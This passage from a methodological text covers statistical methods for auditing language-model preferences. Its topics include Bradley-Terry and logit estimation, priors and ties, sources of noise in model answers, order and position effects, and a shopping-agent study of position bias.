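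Maximum likelihood can fail in two ways. The first occurs when the comparison graph, which links every pair of options that were compared, is disconnected. Suppose an auditor compares people with people and pets with pets, but never a person with a pet. Adding 5 to every person's score changes none of the predicted probabilities for the compared pairs, so the data cannot show whether the language model favours people over pets. Software may still list all the scores together, with an arbitrary convention setting the gap between the two groups.

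The second failure occurs when one side always wins. If the athlete beats the executive in all twenty questions, a gap of 2 gives that record a probability of 8 per cent, a gap of 4 gives 70 per cent and a gap of 6 gives 95 per cent. A larger gap always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit, and any finite number the software reports depends on when it stopped. As Fang and colleagues explain, L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that finite estimates exist only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, at least one option in each group has beaten an option in the other.

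Ford's condition can fail even if every option has both won and lost. A list of medical cures and natural disasters may produce close contests within each group, but if no disaster ever beats a cure, the estimated distance between the two groups is infinite.

This is normal at temperature zero, where repeated answers hardly vary. If a language model's choices follow one ranking, all the estimated gaps are infinite. Inconsistent choices can make the estimates finite, because every option in a cycle loses at least once, but the resulting distances depend on which choices happen to be inconsistent.

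### What a prior adds

The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes which scores are plausible before any answers come in. Multiplying it by the likelihood pulls extreme scores towards the centre. A ridge penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, has the same effect as a normal prior.

For the record of twenty wins to none, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 on each score gives a most probable gap of about 2.6, which implies that the athlete would win 93 per cent of future contests. With a standard deviation of 3, the gap is about 4.4 and the implied win rate is 99 per cent. The order is the same under both priors, but the size of the gap depends largely on which prior the auditor chooses, so a report that discusses gaps should state the prior.

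A prior also produces finite scores when the comparison graph is disconnected. It centres people and pets on the same value, so the scores compare the two groups by assumption rather than from data.

### Ties

The standard Bradley-Terry model has no place for "equal", because the two winning probabilities must add up to 1. There are two classic extensions. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, supposes that the chooser declares a tie unless the difference in realised utility exceeds a threshold:

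P(i wins) = π(i) / (π(i) + θπ(j)), with θ at least 1

The remaining probability goes to the tie. Davidson's, from 1970, treats the tie as a third outcome with a strength of its own, ν√(π(i)π(j)), so that

P(i wins) = π(i) / (π(i) + π(j) + ν√(π(i)π(j)))

Two equally strong options tie a third of the time in Rao and Kupper's model with θ = 2 and in Davidson's with ν = 1. If one option is four times as strong as the other, the same settings give the stronger option 67 per cent wins, 22 per cent ties and 11 per cent losses in Rao and Kupper's model, and 57, 29 and 14 per cent in Davidson's.

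The difference matters to an auditor who discards ties. The decisive answers still split 4 to 1 under Davidson's model, so discarding ties doesn't distort the ratio, but they split 6 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's, which exaggerates the gap. Counting each tie as half a win for each side understates the gap under both models, giving 2.5 to 1 under Davidson's and 3.5 to 1 under Rao and Kupper's.

### Can token scores be read as utilities?

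The logit formula is the softmax rule from the start of this account, with V(i) equal to the token score divided by the temperature. Buchanan and Foster build their audit on this match. Their argument has five premises:

1. The software draws the answer letter from the token scores by the softmax rule.
2. The softmax rule gives exactly the probabilities of a logit model in which the scores are utilities and the temperature sets the size of the noise.
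3. Within a prompt, the score of a letter equals κV + ζ, where V is the utility of the option behind the letter. The constant ζ is the same for every token in that prompt, and the multiplier κ is the same in every prompt.
4. V belongs to the option, and stays the same when its letter, its position or the rest of the menu changes.
5. For portfolios, V depends on return and risk in a specific way.

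If all five hold, an auditor can read a language model's attitude to risk from its token scores.

The first premise depends on the sampling settings, and the auditor can make it true by switching off top-p sampling. The second is a theorem, which the Gumbel derivation above proves. It holds for every network and every prompt, including prompts that have nothing to do with preference, so it is no evidence that a language model has preferences. For example, after "The capital of France is", the scores for "Paris" and "Lyon" also satisfy a logit model, but nobody would conclude that the network prefers Paris.

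Within one prompt, the identity guarantees that the tokens form a ranking without cycles, because each token has one score. It also guarantees that the odds between A and B stay exactly the same if the operator blocks the letter C. But adding a third option to the text of the question creates a new prompt, for which the network computes new scores, so those odds may change.

The third and fourth premises are therefore empirical. Suppose the network scores the athlete 0.85 above the executive in one prompt, and the executive 0.85 above the pensioner in another. A single set of utilities would require it to score the athlete 1.7 above the pensioner in a third prompt, but the softmax rule also allows it to score the athlete 2 below the pensioner there.

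Buchanan and Foster recognise this in the body of their paper, where they present their consistency axioms as restrictions to test, not as consequences of the architecture. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that the mapping from scores to utility "follows from the softmax rule rather than from an auxiliary assumption". The softmax rule supplies only the second premise, and the third is an auxiliary assumption.

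The identity also covers only a single draw. If a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the scores for the final letter depend on that reasoning. The overall probability of "A" is an average of logit probabilities, one for each possible chain of reasoning, and this average generally doesn't follow the logit model.

### The design of the portfolio study

For this reason Buchanan and Foster chose twelve models that answer without reasoning first. Seven are open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The other five are proprietary models, namely GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

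Each prompt gives the annual expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, allows only A or B as an answer, and ends with the words "I choose Option". Expected returns range from 2 to 18 per cent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 per cent.

The tokenizers of the open-weight models contain six or seven tokens that amount to the letter A, such as versions with a leading space or in lower case. Buchanan and Foster score the letter by adding up the probabilities of these tokens. This fits the logit model because the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is also Gumbel, as Heckman (2023) notes in *Probabilistic Choice Models*, so a group of tokens behaves like one option.

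Before estimating anything, they test each model for consistency with six indices.

| Index | Menus | Requirement for a full score | Prompts per open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All two-option menus | All probability falls on the permitted letters | 7,786 |
| Reflexivity | A portfolio against itself | An even split | 170 |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio has a higher return and lower risk | The better portfolio is more probable | 680 |
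| Transitivity | Three portfolios, two at a time | The third choice agrees with the first two | 1,080 |
| Continuity | Steps from a worse to a better portfolio, each against a fixed one in between | The preference switches somewhere along the way | 660 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A pair with and without a third portfolio that is worse than both | The odds within the pair stay the same | 930 |

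They then estimate attitudes to risk with the utility function V = μ − βR, where μ is the expected return and R is the squared standard deviation plus the squared return. A positive β means risk aversion. In their sample prompt, one portfolio returns 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and the other returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, so R is 125 for the first and 544 for the second. The second has a return 7 higher and an R 419 higher, so a chooser takes it if β is below 7/419, or about 0.017.

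For the open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster regress the score gap on the differences in μ and R over 680 pairs, chosen so that return and risk vary as independently as possible. For the proprietary models, they use 400 pairs, ask about each pair twenty times in each order and fit a logit by maximum likelihood. In both cases, β is minus the ratio of the two fitted weights, so κ cancels if it is constant. By these estimates, all twelve models are risk-averse.

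The six indices differ in how strict they are. Monotonicity, transitivity and continuity depend only on which option is more probable, so a model that chooses a clearly better portfolio 51 per cent of the time gets full marks. Score gaps of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.1 would pass the transitivity test, although a logit with fixed utilities requires the third gap to be the sum of the first two, 1.7. The reflexivity and independence indices fall with any change in the odds. If a third portfolio moves the log-odds of the original pair from 1 to 2, the model still favours the same portfolio, but the independence index falls to 0.54. This difference in strictness partly explains why Buchanan and Foster report near-perfect scores on the first three tests and much lower ones on reflexivity and independence. The high scores support a stable order among portfolios, but they are weak evidence for the constant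 distances that the third and fourth premises require.

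## Where the randomness in a model's answers comes from

The error term in a model of human choice covers whatever the analyst cannot observe, but an auditor of a language model can separate its sources. Two answers to the same question can differ for four reasons: the software drew a different token, the provider's servers computed slightly different token scores, the auditor worded the question differently, or the model wrote a different chain of reasoning before it answered.

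| Source | Can the auditor observe it? | Can the auditor fix it? | Can the auditor randomise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Yes, from token scores or repeated answers | Yes, with temperature 0 | Every fresh call does so |
| Server variation | Only by repeating identical requests | Only on their own hardware | Partly, by spreading calls over time |
| Prompt wording | Yes | Yes | Yes, by drawing from a list of wordings |
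| Reasoning trace | If the provider shows it | Yes, by reusing a saved trace on their own hardware | Every fresh call does so |

The single-utility models in the previous sections assume that errors are independent and identically distributed. This means that knowing the error in one answer doesn't help predict the error in another, and that errors take the same values equally often for every option and on every occasion. Thurstone's Case III gives each option its own variance but still assumes independence. When answers are related, as when a ranking is split into pairwise comparisons, the standard errors from maximum likelihood are too small.

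### Sampling and servers

Token sampling satisfies the assumption almost by construction. Each call in a fresh conversation uses new random numbers, so twenty calls with one prompt are like twenty tosses of one biased coin. An auditor can still violate the assumption by asking all twenty times in a single conversation, where every earlier answer becomes part of the next prompt, or by reusing the same random seed.

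The server is a less familiar source of randomness. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities it returned for the next token. The values fluctuated, although they should have stayed constant. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how busy it is.

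Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a version that also works at temperatures above zero and reduces speed by about 34 per cent. Only people who run the model themselves can choose to use such software.

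A forced choice answered with one letter leaves less room for such divergence. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured token probabilities over 50 runs of each prompt on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The probabilities hardly changed near 0 or 1 but varied noticeably between about 0.1 and 0.9. The softmax rule explains this pattern, because a small change δ in the score gap between two letters changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest when p is one half. Server noise therefore affects the probabilities most in close choices, which also provide most of the information about distances between utilities.

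In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial hosted model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. In 39.5 per cent of test items, three identical requests did not all return the same probability, even though Jev rounds to the nearest hundredth. When they compared log-odds between versions of a contested question, run-to-run noise alone typically contributed 0.15 to 0.17 to the difference. A log-odds increase of 0.16 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 54 per cent, but raises 95 per cent only to 95.7 per cent. Two models that they ran on their own machines showed no such noise.

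An auditor who samples letters at temperature 1 can mostly ignore server noise. If the probability of "A" varies independently from call to call between 0.58 and 0.62, averaging 0.60, the letters still behave like independent draws with a probability of 0.60. At temperature 0, however, server noise can determine which of two nearly tied letters the model returns. Repeated calls can then return a mix of both letters, in proportions that depend on the server's traffic as well as on the gap between the letters' scores.

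Noise also matters to anyone comparing log-odds under two conditions, because it makes the difference look larger than it is. Rajput and colleagues correct for it by running each condition twice. If D is the observed shift between the conditions and r₁ and r₂ are the differences between the two runs of each, they compute

D² − (r₁² + r₂²)/2

When the noise is independent from run to run, the subtracted part equals, on average, the amount noise adds to D². The average over many items therefore estimates the squared systematic shift.

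A provider can also change the model or its software during an audit, so that early and late answers come from different distributions. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They had no independent record to check these against. Two providers declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The average rate, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, implies about a 7 per cent chance of a change during a month-long audit. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, return the log probabilities their method needs. A simpler precaution is to ask all questions in shuffled order and repeat some at the end, as Rajput and colleagues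 did with 15,000 calls.

### A thousand samples from one wording

Prompt wording is random only if the auditor randomizes it. Repeated calls with one prompt are close to independent draws from the model's answers to that prompt, but not from its answers across all wordings of the question.

Suppose a language model saves the athlete 60 per cent of the time, averaged over all reasonable wordings of the question, and the rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An auditor picks one wording and asks it a thousand times. The usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which is correct for that wording. But as an estimate of the average over all wordings, the result has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and asking the same question another thousand times will not help.

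If the auditor draws W wordings at random and takes m samples from each, the variance of the overall rate is

s²/W + v/(Wm)

where s is the standard deviation between wordings and v is the average variance of a single answer within a wording. In the example, s² is 0.0225 and v is 0.2175. More samples shrink only the second part. With twenty wordings and fifty samples of each, the standard error falls to about 0.037, for the same thousand questions.

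| Wordings | Samples of each | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.151 | 11 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.037 | 179 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.018 | 727 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 | 1,000 |

Survey statisticians call this clustering. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers, each to its own randomly drawn wording, that would give the same precision. For n answers in clusters of m, it equals n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of a single answer's variance that comes from the wording, here 0.0225/0.24, or about 0.09. However many times the auditor repeats one wording, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, or about eleven.

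An auditor can estimate the error of the average without knowing s in advance. With twenty wordings, they can calculate the rate for each and divide the standard deviation of the twenty rates by √20. With only one wording, they cannot estimate the error. Asking a thousand wordings once each gives the most precise average, but the auditor cannot then separate the effect of wording from sampling noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of robustness to rephrasing, gives a full breakdown into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation. Its main analysis uses only two parts, so it treats its figure for prompts as an upper bound.

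Asking about more pairs of options does not solve the problem either. If a particular wording adds 0.3 to the athlete's utility, it does so in every comparison. As the auditor adds pairs, the fitted utility will stay 0.3 too high while its reported standard error shrinks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of AI evaluations. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time did so less and less often as the number of test items grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

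The right design depends on which wordings the auditor wants to generalise to. A thousand samples of one prompt are right for a product that always uses that prompt, but a claim about what a model values needs more than one wording. Messing requires the variants of a prompt to keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format and the amount of reasoning the same. Otherwise the variants may measure different things, and their average would have no clear meaning.

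### How much wording changes answers

The standard deviation of 0.15 in the example is invented, and measured effects vary widely. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion-survey questions at temperature 0. They changed only the presentation, for example by asking for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers to the same survey.

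In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues had the models judge cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach significantly changed its preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. They count this as instability, arguing that the role shouldn't affect a letter's quality. That is debatable, because a hiring manager and an applicant want different things from a letter, so a sensible person might also judge it differently in each role. The survey result is stronger evidence of instability because the changes there had no bearing on the question.

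Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of prompt wording and random sampling separately. They asked twelve models ten questions from an international values survey, using 30 system prompts that differed in tone and in phrases such as "an average person" and "a typical individual". They also repeated one prompt with ten random seeds. For each model and question, they added the standard deviations across seeds and across prompts, then divided the sum by the spread between models. This noise-to-signal ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs. On a two-dimensional map of cultural values, changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11.

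The ratio somewhat overstates the noise. Standard deviations of independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so two of 0.6 make 0.85, not 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and present their sum as a deliberately cautious upper bound. The ratio also describes a single use of the questionnaire. If the 30 prompts were a random sample of wordings, averaging over them would cut the wording part by a factor of more than five. But the effect of tone is not purely random. The combative prompts moved the models as a group by about half a unit in one direction, and averaging over combative prompts would not remove that shift.

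Counting changed answers can also exaggerate how much a model's answers vary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of whether homosexuality is justifiable in 25 of 29 rewordings, but its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so most of the changes were small. In a forced choice between two options, changes this small would alter the model's answer only if it was close to indifferent between them.

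Other tasks are much less sensitive to wording. Messing broke down the variance of an average safety rating, based on language models' judgments of whether 141 responses were safe. Differences between the judging models accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance, and wording on its own for less than 0.5 per cent. A further 12.4 per cent came from wordings that affected the judges differently, so a rewording could change one judge's ratings without changing the average much. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used as a measure of scale, all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7 per cent of the variance, and accuracy stayed between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent across four wordings.

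These tasks are easier than most audits of values, because exam questions have right answers and 94 per cent of the safety ratings were "safe". When a model strongly favours one answer, a moderate change in the score gap hardly affects its choices, for the same reason that server noise has little effect near 0 and 1. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which answers to value and political surveys shifted with paraphrases and answer formats, and warns against treating such scores as stable traits. Auditors of contested choices should therefore expect wording effects closer to those in the survey studies than to those on MMLU, and measure them on their own questions.

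### Reasoning traces

A reasoning model's chain of thought, known as a trace, is itself a random sample, so across fresh calls the probability of "A" is an average over traces:

P(A) = Σ P(trace) · P(A given trace)

Suppose half the traces lead to log-odds of +3 in favour of the athlete and half lead to −1. The model chooses the athlete with probability 0.95 after the first kind of trace and 0.27 after the second, so the overall choice rate is 0.61. An auditor who counts final answers would report a utility difference of 0.45, which is the log-odds of 0.61. An auditor who averages the final token scores would report 1, and one who reads the scores after a single trace would report +3 or −1.

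Fresh calls are still independent in this example, because each draws its own trace, but the logit formula no longer describes them accurately. If a change in the athlete's description added 1 to the log-odds after every trace, the two values would become +4 and 0, and the choice rate would rise to 0.74. The log-odds of that rate would be 1.05, an increase of only 0.60. The effect of a given improvement on the choice rate therefore depends on how far apart the log-odds are after different traces.

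Clustering returns if an auditor saves one trace and draws many final letters from it. In this example, fifty letters from one trace carry about as much information as two independent answers. Saving several traces and sampling a few letters from each would show how much of the variation arises during the reasoning and how much in the last draw. Chawla and colleagues kept only the final choice, although some of their seven models reason first. They suggest analysing the text of the traces as a future check on whether the separate rankings they infer are real. Describing such persistent differences, in which a model seems to answer from one of several points of view, requires a model of heterogeneity.

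Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove this uncertainty. Messing notes that always taking the most likely token can commit a long trace to an early choice that does not represent the model's usual answers. The Feynman experiment also suggests that a tiny numerical difference can make the text diverge after a hundred tokens, and a reasoning trace may run to thousands. An auditor who wants the average over traces has to sample them.

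### Lucky guesses

Some models of choice add a term for answers that have nothing to do with the options' utilities. Chawla and colleagues borrow one that Jerdee and Newman developed to separate luck from skill in games. With probability α the chooser tosses a fair coin, and otherwise it follows Bradley-Terry:

P(i over j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + exp(−(V(i) − V(j))))

The α term matters most when two options differ greatly in utility. Under ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, the weaker option wins less often as the gap grows, and at a gap of 5 it wins 0.7 per cent of the time. With α at 0.1, it wins 5.6 per cent of the time at that gap, and never less than 5 per cent however large the gap. The term thus keeps a few inexplicable answers from making two options with very different utilities look close.

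A single pair of options is not enough to estimate the guessing rate α. If a model chooses one option 70 per cent of the time, the utility gap could be 0.85 with no guessing, or 1.10 with α at 0.2. Estimating α requires pairs that the rest of the data place far apart in utility, because choosing the lower-utility option in such a pair looks like a guess.

Chawla and colleagues justify the α term by noting that language models refuse some questions and admit to picking at random, but the formula does not match this reasoning very well. It applies the same α to every pair within a ranking, easy or hard, and it changes the predictions least for closely matched options, where the probabilities are already near one half. Their procedure also discards any response that does not name an option, so outright refusals are not in the data used to fit α. The fitted α may instead reflect other behavior,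 such as a habit of picking whichever option comes first, which looks like random choice once the auditor pools both orders. Because the formula treats the random choice on each question as independent, it cannot represent a wording that pushes many answers in the same direction.

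## Order effects and what counts as indifference

Suppose an auditor asks a language model to choose between a car and $3,000, in both orders, and each option wins half the time. The model may be indifferent, meaning that it values the two equally and any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one. It may be unable to compare them, which Mazeika and colleagues call a preferential gap, so that raising the sum to $3,100 would still not give it a preference. It may refuse to choose, and the auditor may count each refusal as half a vote for each option. Or it may show an order effect and always answer "A", so that each option wins in the half of the questions where it is labeled A.

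| Cause of the 50 per cent | Answers in the two orders | Effect of a small improvement to one option |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Mixed letters, or always the same letter | The improved option wins |
| Inability to compare | Mixed letters, or always the same letter | None |
| Refusal | No letter | None |
| Order effect on top of a preference | Always the same letter | None, unless the improvement outweighs the pull of position |

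### The case for reading "always A" as indifference

In Appendix G of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models express indifference by always picking A when the format gives them no other way to do so. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. The favoured letter varies by model. In a random sample of pairs on which the models were undecided, GPT-4o often leaned towards A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. As statistical evidence, they report that averaging over both orders markedly improved the accuracy of the fitted utilities on held-out pairs across a wide range of models.

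Neither result establishes that GPT-4o is indifferent. If it slightly preferred the car to $3,000 but had a stronger bias toward whichever option came first, it would still answer "A" in both orders at $3,000 and choose by content at $1,000 and $10,000, as it did. Averaging would still improve the fit, because it balances out the effect of position whatever the cause.

Testing three sums of money also doesn't show how wide the undecided zone is. If $3,100 were enough to make GPT-4o take the money in both orders, indifference would describe its attitude well. If it answered "A" for every sum from $1,500 to $8,000, it would be more likely that the model cannot compare the two options finely, or that position is overriding a preference.

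### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

Let s be the preference for option i over option j, in log-odds, and let b be the bonus for coming first. If the two are additive, the log-odds of choosing i are s + b when i comes first and s − b when it comes second.

If a model has a preference of 2 for i and a bonus of 6 for whichever option comes first, its log-odds of choosing i are 8 when i comes first and −4 when it comes second. It therefore chooses i with probability 0.9997 in the first order and 0.018 in the second. These probabilities average 0.51, which looks like a tie, though without the bonus the model would choose i 88 per cent of the time. Averaging the log-odds instead gives (8 − 4)/2 = 2, the true preference. An indifferent model with the same bonus would have log-odds of 6 and −6, which average to 0. Both models choose the first option almost every time, but an auditor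 who can read the token scores can tell them apart.

The next table shows how the damage grows with the bonus when the true preference stays at 2.

| Position bonus | Rate when first | Rate when second | Average rate | Log-odds of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.842 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.631 | 0.54 |
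| 6 | 0.9997 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.04 |

The average rate always stays on the correct side of one half, and with a constant bonus a larger preference gives a larger average, but averaging distorts the distances between outcomes. With a bonus of 6, a preference of 4 produces an average rate with log-odds of 0.24, nearly seven times the figure for a preference of 2. No single set of Bradley-Terry scores can generally reproduce such averages, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL*, a method for correcting language models that judge other models' answers. An auditor who fits a single set anyway will see outcomes of moderately different value bunched together.

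The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) extends the correction to longer menus. For a menu of K options, the auditor asks K times, rotating the list by one place each time, and averages each option's log probabilities. Each option appears in each position once, so the position bonuses cancel. However, rotation doesn't change which options are neighbours, and a model processes each option in the context of the others, so the starting order can still affect the answers. The auditor therefore sorts the list alphabetically before rotating it, so that the same set of options always produces the same prompts.

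All of this assumes that the bonus is additive. One pair of options isn't enough to test that assumption, because any two log-odds can be written as a preference plus and minus a bonus. For example, 8 and −4 are 2 plus and minus 6. Testing it requires several pairs, to check whether the recovered preferences are consistent with one another or whether the bonus stays the same size.

### When the auditor has only a few answers

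Averaging log-odds works well with token scores but badly with a handful of sampled letters. Suppose an auditor asks the question in the example above ten times in each order, as Mazeika and colleagues did. About 83 per cent of the time, the model will choose option i all ten times when it comes first and never when it comes second. The observed log-odds are plus infinity and minus infinity, which have no average. A common fix is to add half an answer to every count. The two values become about 3 and −3, which average to 0, so the model appears perfectly indifferent. Asking more questions helps only slowly, because with i in first place the auditor would need about 3,000 questions to expect a single answer for j.

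An auditor can use fewer queries by varying one of the options until the choice switches. Suppose a model choosing between a car and a sum of money takes the money above $2,000 when the money is listed first, but only above $5,000 when it is listed second. If being listed first adds a constant amount to an option's utility, the car's utility lies halfway between the utilities of those two sums. If utility also rises linearly with the logarithm of money, the car is worth about $3,160 to the model. This method requires only the direction of each choice, so it works even when the model answers a question the same way every time.

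### Two identical portfolios

Buchanan and Foster measured the effect of position directly by offering their twelve models the same portfolio as both options. Nine models gave one letter at least 95 per cent of the probability on average. Llama 3.1 70B gave one letter about 87 per cent, and only Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B came near an even split, with about 60 and 58 per cent.

Both letters lead to the same portfolio, so indifference is the only sensible attitude and the bias has no effect on the outcome. The result therefore confirms that a model with no reason to prefer either option may still always answer with the same letter, but it doesn't show that answering this way implies indifference.

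The test also checks whether the position bonus is additive. For Qwen 3 14B, the result implies an average gap of at least 7.7 between the scores of the two letters when the portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster estimated the model's position bonus at 1.4 on menus with different portfolios. For Gemma 4 31B, the corresponding figures are at least 10 and about 0.6. Five of the seven open-weight models show the same pattern. A constant bonus would have been equally large in both settings, so this is evidence for Mazeika and colleagues' view that models fall back on a fixed letter when the content gives them no reason to choose. An auditor therefore shouldn't measure the bonus on identical options and subtract it from other comparisons.

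When the two portfolios differed, position mattered more as the choice became closer. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the seven open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14 per cent of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42 per cent of pairs where both portfolios had equal fitted utility for that model. Both readings of "always A" predict this pattern, because a tie-breaking habit operates only near a tie and a bonus of fixed size can reverse only small preferences.

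### A preference that appears when the setting changes

*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) tested nine models on 18 workplace and value dilemmas in Korean, asking each dilemma 20 times with the options in each order. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 20 times in both orders, so it chose each option exactly 50 per cent of the time overall. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places and chose the same side 93 per cent of the time.

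Won and colleagues call a dilemma locked if the model picks the same letter most often in both orders of the options. A model that chose each answer by a fair coin toss would lock about six of the 18 dilemmas. Opus locked 11 when they used Anthropic's command-line client, seven when they called the model directly, and four when they also let it reason first. They also measured average commitment, on a scale from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for unanimity. Opus's commitment in the three setups was 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64. DeepSeek V4 Flash locked all 18 dilemmas through a client that left little room for reasoning, and four with reasoning enabled. Its commitment rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

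DeepSeek may have been indifferent at first and formed a preference only after thinking. That explanation fits Opus less well, because most of its change came from switching clients, with reasoning off in both cases. Won and colleagues argue that a fixed letter under one setup is poor evidence of indifference under another, so they ask auditors to report the share of locked items next to any average. They don't claim that the last measurement gives the models' true values, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

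Reasoning doesn't always reduce order effects. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain themselves before choosing, the estimated position bonus grew in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B it went from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen 3 8B it changed direction.

### Position as a term in the model

Instead of averaging the bonus away, an auditor can estimate it. Cai and colleagues add one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

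log-odds of i over j = V(i) − V(j) + a·b

Here a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and each judging model has its own bonus b. Maximum likelihood estimates the scores and the bonus together, which pools information across pairs and helps when each pair has only a few answers. Pairs are informative about b when the preference and the bonus nearly cancel and the answers are mixed. If no preference on the list is large enough to overcome the bonus, the estimate of b grows without limit, just as scores do when one side always wins.

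The questions must also let the auditor separate a preference for an option from a preference for its position. If every question lists a person first and a pet second, a preference for people looks the same as a preference for the first position. Asking one pair in both orders is enough to separate them, provided that the comparisons link all the options. Cai and colleagues prove that the auditor doesn't even have to repeat a pair. Comparing each pair among three options once is enough, whatever order each pair is shown in. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) proposed a similar term for order effects because asking every question in both orders doubles the number of questions.

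Correcting for order with a single term b assumes that the bonus for the first option is the same for every pair. This does not hold for Qwen 3 8B. Buchanan and Foster estimated its b at 0.30 on menus that they had selected for statistical efficiency and at about −1 on randomly drawn menus. Its b is an average that depends on the questions, so a single correction would shift some comparisons in the wrong direction.

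In most prompts the option labelled "A" also comes first, so b combines the effect of the label with the effect of position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that the label matters more than the position. Chawla and colleagues gave their options random identifiers so that a preference for one label wouldn't favour the same position every time. Buchanan and Foster also tried random labels and found no meaningful difference.

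### The shopping-agent experiment

Products on a shopping page have positions but no letter labels. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that shows eight products in two rows of four. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a screenshot of the page and asked each model to buy something suitable for a typical person and explain its choice. The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. In every version, they shuffled the products, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned tags such as "Sponsored" at random.

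They then fitted a conditional logit, the weighted-sum model described earlier. It included terms for row, column, tags, the logarithm of price, rating and the logarithm of the number of reviews, plus a constant for each product. Because the shuffling made a product's position independent of its quality, the row and column terms measure the average effect of position itself.

All three models favoured the top row, with coefficients of 1.22 for Claude, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini, but they differed on columns. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased shopper would choose each position 12.5 per cent of the time, while the fitted coefficients would imply the following shares.

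| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

The coefficients can also be used to express the effect of position as an equivalent change in price. For Claude, the top row adds 1.22 to utility and each unit of log price subtracts 1.62, so a move to the top row offsets a rise of 1.22/1.62 = 0.75 in log price, or slightly more than a doubling of the price. For GPT-4.1 the move offsets nearly a doubling, and for Gemini a rise of about 17 per cent.

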